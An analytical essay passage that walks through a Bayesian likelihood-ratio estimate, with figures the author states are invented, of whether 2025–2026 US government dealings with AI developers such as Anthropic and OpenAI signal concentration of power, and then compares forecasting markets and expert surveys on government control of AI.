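A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another, by dividing the observation's probability under the first by its probability under the second. Suppose a government would punish a developer for refusing its terms 30 percent of the time if power were concentrating, and 10 percent of the time under routine procurement. The ratio is 3. Seeing the punishment should therefore make concentration look more likely, even though punishment would be fairly unlikely in both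 cases.

To combine several ratios, start with the odds before seeing any evidence and multiply. A probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. In this example, "concentration" means that one of the other three readings describes where the relationship is heading better than routine procurement does. It does not mean that a coup is coming. **All the numbers are invented to show the method, and nobody has measured them.**

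| Observation | Ratio | Odds afterward | Probability afterward | Final result if we leave this step out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 to 9 | 10% | |
| Awards to four developers | 1.1 | 1.10 to 9 | 11% | 33% |
| Looser usage policies | 1.3 | 1.43 to 9 | 14% | 29% |
| Request for fewer refusals | 2 | 2.86 to 9 | 24% | 21% |
| Punishment of Anthropic | 3 | 8.58 to 9 | 49% | 15% |
| More suppliers | 0.7 | 6.01 to 9 | 40% | 43% |
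| Court strikes down one designation | 0.8 | 4.80 to 9 | 35% | 40% |

The whole calculation is 1.1 × 1.3 × 2 × 3 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 4.8. Odds of 4.8 to 9 are a probability of 4.8 ÷ 13.8, or about 35 percent.

Nearly all of the shift in this example comes from the request and the punishment, the two observations about how officials dealt with a developer's limits in the first two months of 2026. The other four observations alone would lower the estimate slightly, from 10 percent to 8. The contracts themselves, which got most of the headlines in 2025, hardly affect the estimate.

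**Multiplying ratios is valid only if each observation adds new information.** Two newspapers that print the same wire story count as one report. The same problem arises here, because the disputed OpenAI amendment and the ban on Anthropic both came soon after Hegseth's "any lawful use" directive of January 9, 2026. OpenAI and the government signed paperwork for the amendment four weeks after the directive, and the ban followed three weeks later.

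If the directive caused both the punishment and the request, someone who already knew about the first should not have been surprised by the second. Counting them as one piece of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3, gives a combined ratio of 1.1 × 1.3 × 3 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 2.4. Odds of 2.4 to 9 are a probability of about 21 percent.

The lower figure seems closer to the truth. Officials who had been told to remove suppliers' restrictions would ask for fewer refusals, so the request adds little evidence beyond the directive itself. The punishment adds more, because the "any lawful use" rule didn't require penalties that would affect Anthropic's other customers.

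Some of the reassuring evidence should also count for less. The Pentagon's own ban had removed its only frontier model for classified work, so it needed new suppliers whether or not power was concentrating. More suppliers also do little to restrain a government that gets the same terms from each. If we treat the new suppliers as neutral evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1, the estimate rises from 21 percent to 28 percent.

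The court step is also out of date because it reflects the August ruling, which Kelley reported, but not the September ruling that upheld the other designation. If the September ruling has a ratio of 1.25, just enough to cancel the August one, the 21 percent becomes 25 percent, or 32 percent if we also treat the new suppliers as neutral. The September ruling should count for something because it makes it easier for officials to punish the next developer, though a reader could fairly object that even a defeat in court shows that courts are still hearing such cases.

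The starting estimate matters as much as any of this. Two people who agree about every event of 2026 could still disagree about how worried to be because they started from different estimates. With the pair counted once, an estimate of 5 percent would rise to 11 percent, and an estimate of 20 percent would rise to 38 percent.

A single figure for concentration also doesn't show which kind is becoming more likely. Suppose the original 10 percent included 6 points for state command and 2 each for supplier leverage and fusion. Suppose also that, compared with routine procurement, the punishment was 4.5 times as likely under state command, equally likely under supplier leverage and half as likely under fusion. Weighted by their starting probabilities, those ratios average to the same 3. After that one observation, state command would rise from 6 percent to 22.5, while supplier leverage would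 fall from 2 percent to 1.7 and fusion from 2 percent to 0.8.

So the episode that most raises the total also makes a merger of state and developer power look less likely. This holds whatever the exact numbers are, as long as partners who have pooled their power are less likely to attack each other than an ordinary buyer and seller.

### What distorts the evidence

Secrecy is the most obvious problem, but it doesn't clearly push the estimate in either direction. Biddle and his colleagues had to sue for the contracts, but governments would keep military contracts secret whichever of the four readings is right. A less obvious problem is that open quarrels are easier to see than quiet agreements. We know a great deal about Anthropic because it refused, sued and obtained the government's documents in court. A developer that gave in after a private phone call would have left almost no trace, and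 neither would officials who quietly accepted a developer's limits.

Press releases exaggerate the size of the awards. Both sides benefit from a headline about $200 million, since officials want to look ambitious and companies want to look trusted. Someone who treated the four ceilings as money already earned might give the awards a ratio of 1.5 instead of 1.1, which would raise the estimate from 35 percent to 42. Descriptions of the suppliers can also exaggerate. DW's report on the May agreements refers to seven "AI giants", but one of them was the startup Reflection.

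Threats can also overstate the power of the person making them. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic is good evidence of his intentions but weaker evidence of his power, since the government later admitted that no law authorized the ban.

The evidence for state command may also reflect the habits of one administration rather than a lasting trend. Nearly all of it comes from a few officials in early 2026, and a different president could appoint people who would simply have changed suppliers in the same situation.

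A new secretary could quickly withdraw the January directive, but later secretaries of either party can use the September ruling unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. An estimate for the next two years should therefore weigh the character of current officials heavily, while an estimate for the next twenty should give more weight to the precedent they have won.

### What forecasters expect

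Published forecasts ask mainly whether the government will take control of a developer, which is the extreme form of state command.

| Source | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2025 | Will the US government take control of an American AI company or project before 2029? | 20% |
| Kalshi market, March 2026 | Will it take operational control of a private AI company or project before 2030? | 37% |
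| Kalshi market, spring 2026 | The same | 40% |
| IAPS workshop | If the US is first to build a specified kind of advanced AI by 2035, will a government-led project build it? | 34% |

The 20 percent figure comes from Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), where 82 people had made forecasts before the dispute with Anthropic became public. PredictMarketCap (2026) recorded the 37 percent figure, which was the March price on Kalshi, a market where people bet real money on events. The February ban may not explain the gap, because the Kalshi question allows an extra year and attracts different people, who may have been just as pessimistic before the ban. The Kalshi odds are about 2.3 times the Metaculus odds, close to the 2.4 in the more cautious version of the worked example, but for the same reasons the match is probably a coincidence.

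The Kalshi prices are also weak evidence. Octagon AI counted only 419 contracts traded by the time the price reached 40 percent. Buying one side of all those trades at around 40 cents each would have cost less than $200. The price fell nine points on April 16 and recovered two days later for no apparent reason.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney used a more careful method in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. They gave six professional forecasters and five policy experts data on who had built earlier inventions, such as the computer and the atomic bomb, and had them discuss the question before settling on estimates. The forecasters' estimates averaged 28 percent and the policy experts' averaged 40 percent. Participants were very unsure, and their 90 percent confidence intervals ran from 11 to 61 percent on average.

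The participants' breakdown of the 34 percent is more useful than the total because it shows they thought the government, if it took the lead, would more likely do so through agreements than by force. They gave 14 percent to a consortium led by the government, 9 percent to a single private contractor and 4 percent to a government laboratory, but only 4 percent to a nationalized company and 3 percent to a company under legal compulsion. If the government did take the lead, they gave a 46 percent chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control the project, or about 16 percent overall.

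Government control doesn't necessarily concentrate power, since a consortium that reported to Congress might be easier to check than a private company that reports only to its owners. The Cairo Review makes the related point that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. Taking an ownership stake would be a milder step. FutureSearch estimated in June 2026 that the government had a 20 percent chance of taking a stake in Anthropic by January 2027, and noted that the government was already negotiating with OpenAI.

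Two larger surveys come closer to the harm people fear but are less specific about its cause. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Those who rated power centralization gave it an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions, and 11 percent with cost-effective ones. The survey's definition of power centralization covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as control by a small group, and a financial loss above $100 billion could count as a catastrophe. A respondent could therefore have given a high number without expecting any change in how governments treat developers.

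The other survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about democracy. The median expert gave roughly a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI advances rapidly. Without assuming rapid progress, the experts expected about as many authoritarian states as today. They seem to think the speed of AI progress matters a great deal, which fits Forethought's view that the danger depends on systems far more capable than those of 2025.

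The same panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on June 10, 2026. Two days later, the US government ordered a suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't meet the forecast's terms, because Anthropic had already released both models, but officials intervened much sooner than many of the panelists would have guessed.
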